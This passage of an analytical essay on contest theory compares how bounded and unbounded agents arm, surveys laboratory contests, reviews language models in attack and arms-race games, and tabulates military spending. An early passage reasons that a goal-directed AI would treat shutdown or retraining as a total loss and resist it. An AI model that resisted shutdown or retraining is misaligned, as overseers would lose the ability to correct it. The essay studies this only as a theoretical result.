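The rival's condition becomes 100 + G2 = √20,000, so the rival spends 41.4 units. The bounded agent wins with probability 100/141.4, or 71 percent. Total output is 58.6 units, all produced by the rival, whose expected share is 17 units. Two unbounded agents would each have spent 50 units and expected to receive 50.

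For an AI, losing some of its computers to a rival would be a partial loss, while a shutdown or retraining toward another goal would be a total one. The same goal could therefore lead it to ignore the threat to its computers and put all its resources into resisting shutdown or retraining.

The size of the need also works in opposite directions in the two contests.

| Output needed | Arms if they divide (bounded, rival) | Arms if winner takes all (bounded, rival) | Bounded agent wins |
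|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 and 10 | 100 and 41 | 71% |
| 25 | 4.3 and 25 | 100 and 41 | 71% |
| 50 | 50 and 50 | 100 and 41 | 71% |
| 80 | Out of reach | 72 and 48 | 60% |
| 150 | Out of reach | 12.5 and 37.5 | 25% |

An agent with a larger need requires more arms when the agents divide the output. If the winner takes everything instead, an agent with a large need has to limit how much it arms, because winning is worthless to it if too little output is left, so the agent with the most modest goal can devote the most to fighting.

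The example's value of m is a guess, like most in this literature. *The Power of Money* (Schroyen and Treich, 2016) cites one estimate, by Hwang (2009), which put m at about 0.7 for battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.4 for battles in the Second World War. Across this range, the bounded agent still spends everything on arms, and it wins 69 percent of the time at m = 0.7 and 75 percent at m = 3.4.

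The low-arming result is more sensitive to m, the decisiveness of conflict. When the agents divide the output, the rival spends 10 × m on arms. The bounded agent needs only 0.1 units of arms at m = 0.7 but 16 at m = 3.4, so holding even a small share requires heavy arming when conflict is very decisive.

### When spare resources have another use

The bounded agent spends everything only because its spare resources are otherwise useless. Suppose instead that each unit it spends on arms lowers its probability of success by c, perhaps because it could have used that unit to check its work. Under winner-take-all, it then maximizes

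G1/(G1 + G2) − c × G1

and stops arming when G2/(G1 + G2)² = c. Dividing this by the rival's condition gives G2 = 200 × c × G1, and therefore

G1 = 200/(1 + 200c)²

This is the earlier formula for unequal stakes, with stakes of 1/c for the bounded agent and 200 for the rival.

| Cost per unit (c) | Bounded agent's arms | Rival's arms | Bounded agent wins | Success after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
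| 0 | 100 | 41 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.002 | 100 | 41 | 71% | 51% |
| 0.005 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 22 | 44 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.02 | 8 | 32 | 20% | 4% |

At c = 0.005, the bounded agent arms exactly as much as an unbounded one. Above that it arms less, and below about 0.002 it still spends everything.

The formula penalizes the agent for arming even when it loses the contest. But an AI can use spare resources to count its paperclips only if it still has the paperclips. If spare resources help only a winner, the probability of success is the chance of winning multiplied by 1 − c × G1. The agent then arms more heavily, with 62 units at c = 0.005, 36 at 0.01 and 20 at 0.02.

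How much an agent arms depends on what else it could do with its least useful units. If it has excellent uses for its first 20 spare units and none for the other 70, it keeps the 20 and puts the 70 into arms. It would arm lightly only if it had something worthwhile to do with nearly all of its resources.

A little security has a much larger effect. If a tenth of the bounded agent's output were safe from the rival, the agent could produce 100 units, spend nothing on arms and be sure of keeping 10.

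### Stopping at enough

The figure of 0.56 depends on an assumption about what the agent does once it has enough. An agent that receives its 10 units for certain has achieved its goal, so spending more on arms neither helps nor hurts it. Every level of arms from 0.56 to 100 is therefore part of some equilibrium. For example, both agents could spend 50, and the bounded agent would receive 50 units, 40 more than it needs.

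If arming has even a small cost, the agent will choose to spend exactly 0.56. But if it has a small doubt about whether it will receive its share, or whether 10 units will be enough, it might aim for 25 and spend 4.3, which is still far less than its unbounded rival spends.

When the winner takes everything, an agent that is satisfied with some probability of success q, instead of the highest one possible, can stop at

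G1 = 200 × q²

The agent needs 2 units of arms for a 10 percent chance, 18 for 30 percent, 50 for an even chance and 98 for 70 percent. A 90 percent chance would take more than the 100 units it has. Telling an agent to stop at a sufficient chance therefore saves resources only if the required chance is low. An agent that required 90 percent, and got as close as it could, would spend all 100.

### Two bounded agents

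Suppose the rival also needs only 10 units. If the two divide the output and each spends no more than it has to, neither arms. Each produces 100 units, takes half of the total and has ten times what it needs. Unbounded agents cannot keep this peace under the ratio form, but these two can because neither wants everything.

If the winner takes all, the agents arm until only 10 units of their combined output remain, since any less would make victory worthless. In the symmetric equilibrium, each spends 95 units and has an even chance of winning. Any other split of the 190 units is also an equilibrium, provided neither agent spends more than 100. The agents end up with enough output for only one of them, when together they could have produced enough for 20.

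| Pair of agents | Total arms if they divide | Total arms if winner takes all |
|---|---|---|
| Two unbounded | 100 | 100 |
| One bounded, one unbounded | 10.6 | 141 |
| Two bounded | 0 | 190 |

So replacing unbounded agents with bounded ones makes a contest over shares more peaceful but a contest for survival more wasteful. The two bounded agents would both gain from agreeing to share, but they would have to agree before they arm, because arming leaves too little for both.

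### Is a bounded agent just a very cautious one?

Economists have rarely studied agents whose wants have a limit, but they have studied risk aversion, and a bounded goal looks like the extreme case of it.

Suppose an agent values x units of output at x^a, where a is between 0 and 1. A lower a means that the value of extra output falls off faster. When two such agents fight over their combined output and the winner takes all, each puts the following share of its resources into arms:

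m/(m + a)

At m = 1 and a = 0.5, this share is two thirds, which is what the farmers spent when they valued grain by its square root. At a = 0.1 it is 91 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as a approaches zero.

Against a risk-neutral rival, an agent with a = 0.5 wins 59 percent of the time, and one with a = 0.25 wins 67 percent. Below about a = 0.17, the agent spends all 100 units on arms and wins 71 percent of the time, as the bounded agent does. An agent will therefore spend everything on arms if extra output adds very little to its utility, even if its goal has no strict limit.

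In *Risk Aversion in Contests*, Skaperdas and Gan (1995) found that the more risk-averse side always has a better chance of winning if the contestants have limited liability. As Schroyen and Treich describe that model, the loser "dies" and gets nothing, while the winner keeps whatever it did not spend. The loser in the winner-take-all example also ends up with no output, however much it produced.

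Skaperdas and Gan found that, without limited liability, risk aversion can either raise or lower spending on a contest. Sahm (2017) explains why in *Risk Aversion and Prudence in Contests*. Spending reduces what a cautious agent has for certain, which discourages it from spending, but also makes losing less likely, which it values. In *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, Konrad and Schlesinger (1997) also found that risk aversion can have either effect on spending to win a prize.

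The result often depends on what economists call prudence. A prudent agent would rather face a given risk when it is rich than when it is poor, so it is reluctant to spend resources it may need if it loses. Treich showed in *Risk-Aversion and Prudence in Rent-Seeking Games* that two identical risk-averse rivals spend less than risk-neutral ones if and only if they are prudent.

The effect can be small, as in the example of the ownerless granary, where two risk-neutral farmers each spent 25 sacks' worth of hours to win 100 sacks. If each farmer also has 100 sacks' worth of hours and values his total by its logarithm (a common assumption, which implies prudence), each spends about 22. Sahm gives an example in which a contestant who is risk-averse but not prudent spends exactly as much as his risk-neutral opponent.

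Risk aversion clearly raises arming when the agents fight over everything they produce, partly because the loser would not have kept its output anyway, so only the winner ends up with less for having armed. *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments* finds that the effects of greater risk aversion reverse when only the winner pays.

Konrad and Schlesinger also found that risk aversion always reduces spending that makes the prize larger, which suggests a second reason. In a fight over harvests, farming makes the prize larger, so a cautious agent has less reason to farm and more resources left for arms.

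Caution no longer resembles satiation when the agents divide the output. Skaperdas and Gan found that risk aversion then has no effect on the outcome, so two equal agents each spend 50 on arms however low a is. Only an agent that wants nothing beyond 10 units cuts its spending to 0.56.

Giving an agent an almost bounded goal won't always limit how much it arms. Suppose the agent always places some small value on extra output, and gives up only output to arm. It then arms like an unbounded agent if it and its rival divide the output, and like a bounded agent if the winner takes all.

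### Does more wealth mean more arms?

A bounded agent with 100 units has 90 more than it needs, so its behavior also depends on how surplus wealth changes a contestant's incentives. Schroyen and Treich identify two opposing effects. A richer contestant gives up less when it spends a unit, but it also gains less from winning more wealth. They separate the effects by studying three kinds of contest.

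In their "privilege contest," contestants pay with wealth and win something that can't be measured in wealth, such as status or an ideological victory. Only the cost effect operates, so richer contestants spend more. With the values in one of their numerical examples, doubling both sides' wealth from 10 to 20 raises each side's spending from 6.4 to 14.6, a larger share of its wealth.

In an "ability contest," such as a sport, contestants put in physical or mental effort to win wealth. Only the benefit effect applies, so richer contestants try less hard. In the paper's example, raising both contestants' wealth from 6 to 16 cuts effort by about a third.

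When both the payment and the prize are wealth, the two effects largely cancel. They cancel exactly if an agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich it is. Under a more common assumption about preferences, the rich spend somewhat more, but in Schroyen and Treich's example, a rise in wealth from 10 to 18 increases spending only from about 3.3 to 3.6. They conclude that the theory doesn't support any general claim that the rich lobby more, or that poverty and inequality cause conflict.

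The bounded agent in the winner-take-all example is close to a contestant for a privilege. Success is worth just as much to it when it is rich, while its resources are worth less. If it has R1 units and its rival has R2, it spends all of R1 and wins with probability

√(R1/(R1 + R2))

as long as its rival has enough resources to make its own best reply. With three times its rival's resources, it wins 87 percent of the time. With 60 units against 140, it still wins 55 percent of the time, because the richer agent is unwilling to give up so much output.

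When the two agents divide the output, wealth has the opposite effect. Doubling each agent's wealth from 100 to 200 units reduces the arms the bounded agent needs from 0.56 units to 0.26, because a smaller share of the larger output is enough to meet its goal.

Published models of shared prizes contain milder versions of this result. Long and Vousden (1987), in *Risk-Averse Rent Seeking with Shared Rents*, found that sufficiently risk-averse players each exert less effort when the prize is larger. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2018), in *Rent-seeking incentives in share contests*, derived a similar result for contestants who receive a share of the prize with certainty and whose effort is a separate burden, such as tiring work, instead of a deduction from the prize.

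For example, suppose each of two farmers wants to minimize 1,000 divided by the sacks he receives, plus the hours he spends on arms. If they divide a granary of 100 sacks with m = 1, each spends 10 hours on arms. If the granary holds 200 sacks, each spends only 5, because an extra sack matters less to a farmer who already gets plenty.

Dickson and colleagues offer their model as an explanation for bitter fights over shrinking public budgets. They cite Ponticelli and Voth, who found that spending cuts caused social unrest in Europe between 1919 and 2008. In Colombia, by contrast, violence rose when oil became more valuable. A later paper by Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2021) may help reconcile the two cases. They find that a more valuable resource leads to more conflict when outside markets set its price, since the winner can sell any surplus. Otherwise, the effect depends on preferences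 or technology.

Grossman and Mendoza (2002) find a similar effect of scarcity in *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*. In their model, consumption raises a person's chance of survival, and raises it more when resources are scarce. People therefore put more time into appropriation when they have little. They also do so when they expect abundance later, because survival is then worth more. An agent that will certainly reach its goal if it survives the next few months could likewise have a strong reason to arm now.

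### Taking only what it needs

None of these contest models includes an agent that stops wanting more at some point, and no published model seems to combine such an agent with a choice of how much to arm. The closest model with satiation is *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007), in which a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has, but every agent can consume only a limited amount.

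Goods end up distributed as if the agents had chosen in order of strength, with the strongest taking its favorite bundle and the next choosing from what remains. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that without the limit on consumption, the strongest agent would take everything. They concede that people's desire for wealth may have no bound, but they attribute that desire to a wish for influence, display or status, which they think economists should model differently from basic needs.

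In the jungle model, strength is fixed and using it takes no resources, so the model cannot predict arming. But it suggests a change to the winner-take-all example, in which the bounded agent won 58.6 units and had no use for 48.6 of them. If the agent leaves its rival whatever it doesn't need, a defeated rival loses only 10 units, so the rival's stake in the contest falls from 200 to 10.

At c = 0.01, the bounded agent does better by leaving the surplus behind, because its rival then has little reason to fight. The bounded agent's arms fall from 22 to 8.3 and the rival's from 44 to 0.8, and the bounded agent's chance of winning rises from 33 to 91 percent.

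The two might also settle without a contest. Suppose the bounded agent arms first, and the rival then either hands over 10 units or arms and fights for everything. If the bounded agent has just 0.13 units of arms, the rival expects about 189.9 units from either choice.

However, the rival must believe that the bounded agent wants only 10 units, and an agent with an unbounded goal would have every reason to make the same claim. The bounded agent must also expect to keep its 10 units. If it fears that a rival with 190 units will return for them, the surplus becomes useful to it, and it has a reason to take the surplus too.

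## Do people and language models behave as the models predict?

People in laboratory contests usually spend far more than the Nash equilibrium predicts. In a typical experiment, each subject receives some money and can spend it on tickets in a lottery for a prize. Subjects keep what they don't spend, plus the prize if they win. This is a Tullock contest with m = 1, like the fight over the granary.

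*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) surveyed these studies and found a median overbidding rate of 72 percent. If two farmers overspent by that much on a granary of 100 sacks, each would spend 43 sacks instead of the predicted 25, and together they would use up 86 percent of the prize. Three farmers would spend 115 in total, more than the granary holds. More recent work hasn't overturned the finding, and Song and Trevisan (2026) still described it as consistent.

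Subjects in identical positions also spend very different amounts, whereas in equilibrium they would all spend the same. Sheremeta attributes this to differences in demographics and in how people feel about winning, inequality, risk and losses.

### Why do people overspend?

Sheremeta's survey covers several explanations for overspending. People may make mistakes, enjoy winning for its own sake, care how they do compared with others, or misjudge probabilities. The shape of the payoffs may also matter, because overspending often reduces a player's payoff only slightly. If a farmer's rival spends 43 hours on arms and the farmer does the same, he gains 7 sacks on average. His best reply, about 23 hours, would gain him only 5 more.

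The enjoyment of winning would have to be very strong to explain the whole effect. With m = 1, a farmer who spends 43 sacks in equilibrium must value victory itself at 72, on top of the 100 in the granary.

*Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports that in pooled data from 30 Tullock contests, the overbidding rate rises with the number of contestants. This counts against both a fixed enjoyment of winning, which implies the same rate however many rivals there are, and the evolutionary explanation, which predicts a lower rate as the number of rivals grows.

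Mistakes fit the pattern better. A subject who picks a number at random between 0 and 100 spends 50 on average. That is twice the equilibrium amount when two rivals compete, and more than five times the equilibrium amount when ten do.

The same data show that overbidding first rises and then falls as subjects' starting money increases relative to the prize. Random choice explains the rise, since subjects with more money can make bigger mistakes, but it doesn't explain the fall. So mistakes probably explain a large part of the overbidding, but not all of it.

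People also overspend when the highest spender always wins. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* reports an experiment in which subjects often spent either very little or a great deal. The all-pay auction model predicts such a mixture, but average spending exceeded the equilibrium. When the prize was worth the same to every contestant, many spent more than they could expect it to be worth if they won.

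### Does it matter whether the winner takes everything?

Risk-neutral agents should spend the same whether they divide a prize or the winner takes it all. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) tested this by comparing three contests. In the first, the best performer took the whole prize. In the second, performance determined each contestant's chance of winning the whole prize, and in the third, each contestant's share of it.

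A 2012 version of a paper by Sheremeta, Masters and Cason compares three contests in a laboratory experiment. Effort was highest when the best performer won the whole prize, as the theory predicts. A lottery for the prize and a contest that divides it have the same equilibrium, but subjects made more effort in the lottery and ended up with lower, more unequal payoffs. This gap suggests that people care about winning itself, because a contest that divides the prize has no single winner.

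The result can reverse when people choose whether to compete. In Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, dividing the prize attracted more contestants and produced more total achievement than a winner-take-all tournament. Weaker contestants were less discouraged because even a poor performance earned them something.

### Choosing between production and arms

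Subjects in those contests fought over a prize that already existed. In Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith's *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998), pairs instead divided their resources between producing a joint income and fighting over it, like the farmers fighting over their harvests. The study ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects, some of whom kept the same partner throughout while others changed partners each round.

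In an experiment by Durham and colleagues, the Nash equilibrium predicted behavior much better than full cooperation did, but subjects armed somewhat less than the equilibrium implied. They cooperated more when they kept the same partner, and their choices were further from the equilibrium in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole. When one partner departed from the equilibrium, the other tended to depart in the same direction. The researchers concluded that subjects were partly learning to cooperate.

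The experiment also varied how much subjects could gain by fighting. Subjects produced less when the rules favored fighting, and under some rules the poorer partner narrowed the income gap, as the paradox of power predicts.

Mistakes could explain why people spend too much on a fixed prize but arm too little when they also have to produce. Random choices push average spending up when two rivals compete for a fixed prize. In the fight over harvests, equilibrium arming is much higher, so random choices match it at m = 1 and fall well below it at m = 3.

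Carter and Anderton (2001) used Grossman and Kim's model to separate attack from defense. Defenders first divided their resources between production and defense, and attackers saw this choice before deciding how much to devote to predation. *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) reports that the amount of predation changed when the experimenters made it more effective relative to defense.

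### Anarchy with and without a government

In Duffy and Kim's own experiment, groups of ten students at the University of Pittsburgh chose in each of 30 rounds whether to be producers or predators. Producers also chose what fraction of their time to spend on defense. The instructions avoided words such as "predator" and "defense" so that students would respond to the payoffs rather than the labels.

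If D is the ratio of producers' defense time to their production time, a predator earns 3.4/D times as much as a producer. When producers spend 70 percent of their time on defense, D is 70/30, or about 2.3, and a predator earns about 46 percent more than a producer. When they spend 80 percent, D is 4 and a producer earns more. But a single producer has little reason to defend that much, because doing so reduces his output and mostly protects other people.

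With the choices rounded to steps of 10 percent, the equilibrium has seven predators and three producers, and the producers spend 70 percent of their time on defense. The group produces 9 percent of what it could if everyone worked full time.

In a second version, Duffy and Kim added an eleventh student as a "government agent." Before the others chose their roles, the agent announced how much time every producer had to spend on defense. The agent earned the same as a producer. The best choice was 80 percent of each producer's time, which makes predation unprofitable and raises output to 20 percent of its potential.

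| | No agent, predicted | No agent, observed | Agent, predicted | Agent, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers' time on defense | 70% | 56% | 80% | 79% |
| Predators out of ten | 7 | Slightly above 7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average pay per round | $0.54 | $0.79 | $1.20 | $1.00 |

The first two rows show averages for the last ten rounds of three sessions of each kind. The last row covers all 30 rounds. Duffy and Kim report average earnings of $28.60 without an agent and $34.95 with one, and the last row is based on the assumption that these figures include the $5 each student received for showing up.

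On that assumption, the agent raised pay by about a quarter, although the theory predicted that pay would more than double. Students without an agent did better than predicted because producers spent less time on defense, which left more output for everyone, including the predators. Students with an agent did worse because the agents took about ten rounds to find the right level of defense.

Defense averaged 56 percent but fell to 29 percent in one session. In two rounds of that session, all ten students chose to be predators and nobody produced anything. Hirshleifer called this kind of formless disorder amorphy, though here it didn't last. Most students chose sensibly given what they expected the others to do, so their main difficulty was predicting each other.

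All three agents later tried cutting defense from 80 to 70 percent. They hoped everyone would keep producing out of habit and earn more, but this never worked for long.

The experiment shows that one visible, binding decision can solve a problem that ten separate decisions did not. But the agent could not tax the producers for its own benefit, so the experiment doesn't show that a ruler would make that decision.

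### Does a longer future bring more conflict?

Durham and colleagues' subjects cooperated more when they expected to meet again, but none could remove a partner from the game. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014), Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas studied a game in which winning a fight brings a lasting advantage. Their subjects chose conflict more often when the future mattered more.

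Together, the two experiments support the theoretical result that patience can lead to peace or war, depending on whether a fight can end the rivalry for good.

### What can a few dollars test?

The students in Duffy and Kim's study earned about $30 for 75 minutes, and one poor choice cost them less than a dollar. People may be more careless, or more willing to gamble for fun, when so little is at stake, so the experiments are a poor guide to how much real rivals would spend.

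The experiments are a better guide to the direction of an effect. If subjects arm more in the version where fighting pays better, carelessness can't easily explain the difference, because the stakes were equally small in both versions.

In the basic contest models, multiplying all the payoffs and costs by the same factor doesn't change the predicted percentages. An experimenter could therefore multiply the payments by a hundred and see whether people still overspend by 72 percent. If they overspent by a smaller percentage, carelessness would be the likely cause of the original overspending.

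Payments in an experiment cannot reproduce the stakes of a fight in which the loser starves or is conquered. Experimenters also set the contest's decisiveness, m, so they can measure how people respond to a given m but not what m is in real conflicts.

### Language models in strategic games

Researchers have recently run similar experiments with large language models. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) collected fifteen studies that compare these models with people in strategic games. He found no published comparison for Tullock contests or all-pay auctions, so it is still unclear whether language models overspend in these contests as people do.

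Teo expects language models to follow the predictions more closely than people do. He argues that a language model has been trained on the textbook solutions to well-known games and repeats them, whereas people have limited time and attention. In a contest between two rivals for a prize of 100, a language model should therefore spend 25, the textbook solution.

Some of his evidence fits this, since models came closer than people to equilibrium in several games. But one result in his table, for the prisoner's dilemma, doesn't fit. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. When the game is played once, the equilibrium is never to cooperate. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent, so the model was further from equilibrium.

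The closest thing to a test of contest spending is a tournament of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Because the budget is fixed, the game tests where players send their forces but not how much they choose to arm.

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, gave each player 100 units to divide among nine battlefields. They recruited 222 people and ran three tournaments, in which every strategy played every other once. The first included only people, and the second added a small number of strategies from language models. The third had 207 strategies from people and 207 from 26 language models, with these results:

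| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Battlefields won per match | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Average score (maximum 413) | 238 | 175 |
| Simplest kind of strategy, such as a nearly equal split | 6.8% | 27.1% |
| Five strong battlefields | 48.3% | 18.8% |

The average scores are calculated from the published results for each language model. People took the top ten places in all three tournaments. Their better strategies usually concentrated units on five battlefields but left a few on the others, enough to beat anyone who had abandoned those battlefields. Language models relied heavily on familiar numbers, and about 85 percent of their allocations ended in 0, 1 or 2.

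However, the best language models did better than the average person. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points, Grok 4 averaged 291, GPT-5 averaged 277 and o3 averaged 268. The weakest model averaged 67. The overall human lead may not last, because the gap between strong and weak models is so wide and newer models have come out since the tournament closed in November 2025.

The people were not a typical group either, and many were probably keen on puzzles. They volunteered after seeing the tournament on YouTube or the researchers' social networks, and the prizes were signed popular science books and lunch with one of the researchers.

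### Language models that can attack

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four language models play 320 games in which each agent repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking a peaceful rival, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The agents received this ranking but no numerical payoffs.

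| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents told there are ten periods | 100% |

Most attacks came in the first period. Messages helped partly because agents used them to promise restraint. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance.

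Chupilkin reads the last row as the unraveling that theory predicts. Agents reasoned that they would both attack in period ten, so they had no reason to keep the peace in period nine, and so on back to the start. This is the standard argument for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't always hold in a game that ends with the first attack.

Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points per period, and each agent's score is the sum of its points. In period nine, an agent with a peaceful rival gets 4 points by attacking. If it waits, it gets 3 points in period nine and 2 in period ten, when both attack. Peace until the last period is therefore an equilibrium that gives each agent 29 points. Immediate attack is also an equilibrium, but it gives each only 2. If the outcomes were worth 10, 3, 0 and −1 instead, the peace would unravel as the agents claimed.

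The agents could not know which case they were in. When Gemini concluded that attacking from the start was the only rational strategy, it was probably repeating a textbook argument without checking whether it applied. This supports Teo's idea that models retrieve familiar solutions, but a retrieved solution may be wrong for the game being played.

None of these agents chose how much to arm. An older study comes closer to a simulated arms race. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in charge of eight nations, with actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). All five language models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some escalation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions.

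These language models are several generations old. The simulation also allows so many actions that it has no known equilibrium, so it can't show whether the agents armed more than rational rivals would have. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) uses a simpler game in which agents hold both industrial and military capacity, but it is mainly about deception.

### How much depends on the model and the prompt?

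The choice of language model can matter as much as the rules of the game. Across the four versions of Chupilkin's game, 96 percent of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 33 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet. Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-agent game, but it always did when it was told the game had ten periods.

Affonso (2026) found a similar spread in a much larger study of 25 language models and 38 games. The models behaved alike in games of competition and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The best predictor of a model's cooperation was the company that made it. Cooperation also shifted between generations of models, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

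The evidence is mixed on how much a language model's behavior depends on its prompt, the written instructions it receives. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from synthetic labs*, ran more than 1,000 ordinary auctions with language models as bidders. Simple changes to the prompt had little effect, but giving the models a better way to think about the auction moved their bids much closer to what theory predicts. Chupilkin did not test other wordings of his prompt. He argues that there is no definite set of possible prompts to sample from, but testing a few rewordings, or a version with numerical payoffs, would still have shown how much his results depended on the prompt.

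Prompts also make it easy to test bounded goals. An experimenter could tell a language model that it needs 10 units and that more would be worthless, then let it arm against a rival that wants as much as possible. Human subjects could be given a similar goal by paying a fixed amount to anyone who finishes with at least 10 units. None of the experiments described here did either, so they don't show whether agents with bounded goals would arm lightly when rivals divide the output and heavily when the winner takes all.

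## How much have states and societies spent on security?

Subjects in contest experiments risk a few dollars, but states have armed when their survival was at stake. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), whose figures on military spending are the most widely used, estimates that the world spent $2,887 billion in 2025, the highest total it has recorded. That is $352 per person, but only 2.5 percent of world GDP. GDP counts arms as part of output, so this percentage corresponds to the defense burden in the models.

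The world's military burden was 2.2 percent of GDP in 2016. It was last as high as it is now in 2009. The burden was higher during the Cold War, though any single figure for that period is uncertain because Soviet budgets were secret and Soviet GDP is an estimate. The United States spent roughly 9 percent of GDP on defense at the height of the Vietnam War and 6 percent in the mid-1980s. Western estimates for the Soviet Union in the 1980s were often around 15 percent, and some were much higher. Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of Global Defense Spending* (2026) shows that inflation-adjusted world spending fell after the Soviet collapse.

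The highest recorded military burdens date from the Second World War. Times Higher Education's *Costly cogs of war* (1998) gives figures for 1943, when the war was most intense. Statista's *Annual military spending as a share of national income* shows even higher burdens for Germany and Japan in the last years of the war. For states before the modern era, Skaperdas and Vaidya cite figures by the political scientist David Stasavage, which cover all state spending, not only military spending.

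| Who and when | Military share of national income | Military share of state budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 2.5% | 6.9% on average | SIPRI |
| China, 2025 | 1.7% | | SIPRI |
| United States, 2025 | 3.1% | | SIPRI |
| Russia, 2025 | 7.5% | 20% | SIPRI |
| Israel, 2025 | 7.8% | | SIPRI |
| Algeria, 2025 | 8.8% | 25% | SIPRI |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 40% | 63% | SIPRI |
| United States and Japan, 1943 | Close to 50% | | Times Higher Education |
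| United Kingdom, 1943 | Over 50% | | Times Higher Education |
| Germany and Soviet Union, 1943 | About 67% | | Times Higher Education |
| Germany and Japan, last war years | Over 70% | | Statista |
| Pre-modern states | Usually under 5% for the whole budget | | Skaperdas and Vaidya |

The figure of 40 percent of GDP for Ukraine's military spending overstates what Ukrainians gave up. Military spending was $84.1 billion in 2025, but foreign partners sent $52.2 billion to support the state budget. If all of that aid had gone to the military, Ukraine's own contribution would have been about 15 percent of its GDP. On the other hand, the $84.1 billion leaves out donated weapons, because SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's spending.

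Rulers in early modern Europe often spent well over half of their budgets on war, but those budgets were small relative to the economy. Pre-modern states typically spent less than 5 percent of GDP on everything, often less than 2 percent, and very rarely more than 10. A king who put four fifths of a budget worth 5 percent of GDP into war spent 4 percent of GDP on it, slightly less than Poland spent on defense in 2025.

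The king's accounts also left out much of what his subjects spent on security, so society as a whole spent more than the king did, by an unknown amount. Nobles built castles and towns built walls, often at their own expense. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that until about two centuries ago, most societies' capital and large organizations were heavily weighted toward seizing and guarding wealth.

Official Soviet statistics put military spending in 1943 at 44 percent of national income, far below the two thirds in the table. The choice of prices may explain part of the gap. Harrison (1998) points out in *The economics of World War II* that weapons became cheaper during the war while food became more expensive. The Soviet military burden therefore looks much smaller at wartime prices than at prewar prices.

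### What the Second World War says about the models

Germany and the Soviet Union had the highest military burdens in 1943, and they were the most evenly matched opponents of the war. Harrison estimates that the Allied great powers' combined GDP was at least twice that of the Axis powers throughout the war, and 3.3 times as large by 1944. But the German and Soviet economies were about the same size in 1938. Germany was well ahead by 1942, and the Soviet Union regained only a narrow lead the next year.

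This fits the contest models, in which an extra unit of arms matters most when the odds are close to even. But the two countries were also fighting for their existence, so their stakes were unusually high.

The paradox of power fits the evidence less well. In 1941 the Axis great powers had about half the Allies' GDP, which the model predicts is enough, at m = 1, for them to match the Allies' arms. But from 1942 to 1944 the Allies outproduced them by at least 5 to 2 in every broad category of ground and air weapons.

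One reason may be that poor countries find it hard to arm heavily for long. Harrison writes that their economies tended to collapse under massive attack. As factories switched to making weapons, they had fewer goods to sell to farmers, who then sent less food to the cities. Poor states also lacked the administration to run a war economy. In the First World War, Russia collapsed first, then Austria-Hungary and finally Germany, in order from poorest to richest. China's economy disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937.

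The Soviet Union was the main exception, but this limit affected it too. Harrison's *Soviet national income and the burden of defence, 1937 and 1940-1944* describes the country's commitment of labor to the war as very heavy but not so impressive by wartime standards, partly because its unproductive farms needed so many workers.

The United States had a different advantage in that many of its resources were idle when it began to arm. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, calculated from Defense Department data that soldiers, the military's civilian staff and workers in defense industries rose from 1.8 percent of the labor force in fiscal year 1940 to 40.3 percent in 1944. Civilian unemployment fell from 15.7 to 1.3 percent over the same years, which accounts for more than a third of the increase in defense employment.

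US GDP also nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944, so even with close to half of it going to the war, roughly as much was left for other uses as before. The 1943 burden is therefore a poor measure of what Americans gave up. In the valley, by contrast, every hour a farmer spent on arms reduced his harvest.

### Police, guards and lawyers

Military budgets leave out most of what people spend to protect themselves from their neighbors. SIPRI's military spending figures include paramilitary forces only if they are trained and equipped for military operations, and exclude civil defense.

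Some of these other costs show up in public budgets. Skaperdas and Vaidya report that California budgeted $14.75 billion for prisons and rehabilitation in 2023–24, about 65 percent of what it spent on higher education. They give no national totals for police, private guards, locks or cybersecurity. Spending on locks and cybersecurity is especially hard to add up, since locks are often sold with doors, and programmers who fix security flaws may record the hours as ordinary software work.

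The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev count people instead of dollars. They use the term "guard labor" for work that protects property and enforces rules. Their broadest count, which also includes the armed forces and people who make weapons, was 5.2 million Americans in 2011, or about 3.4 percent of the labor force.

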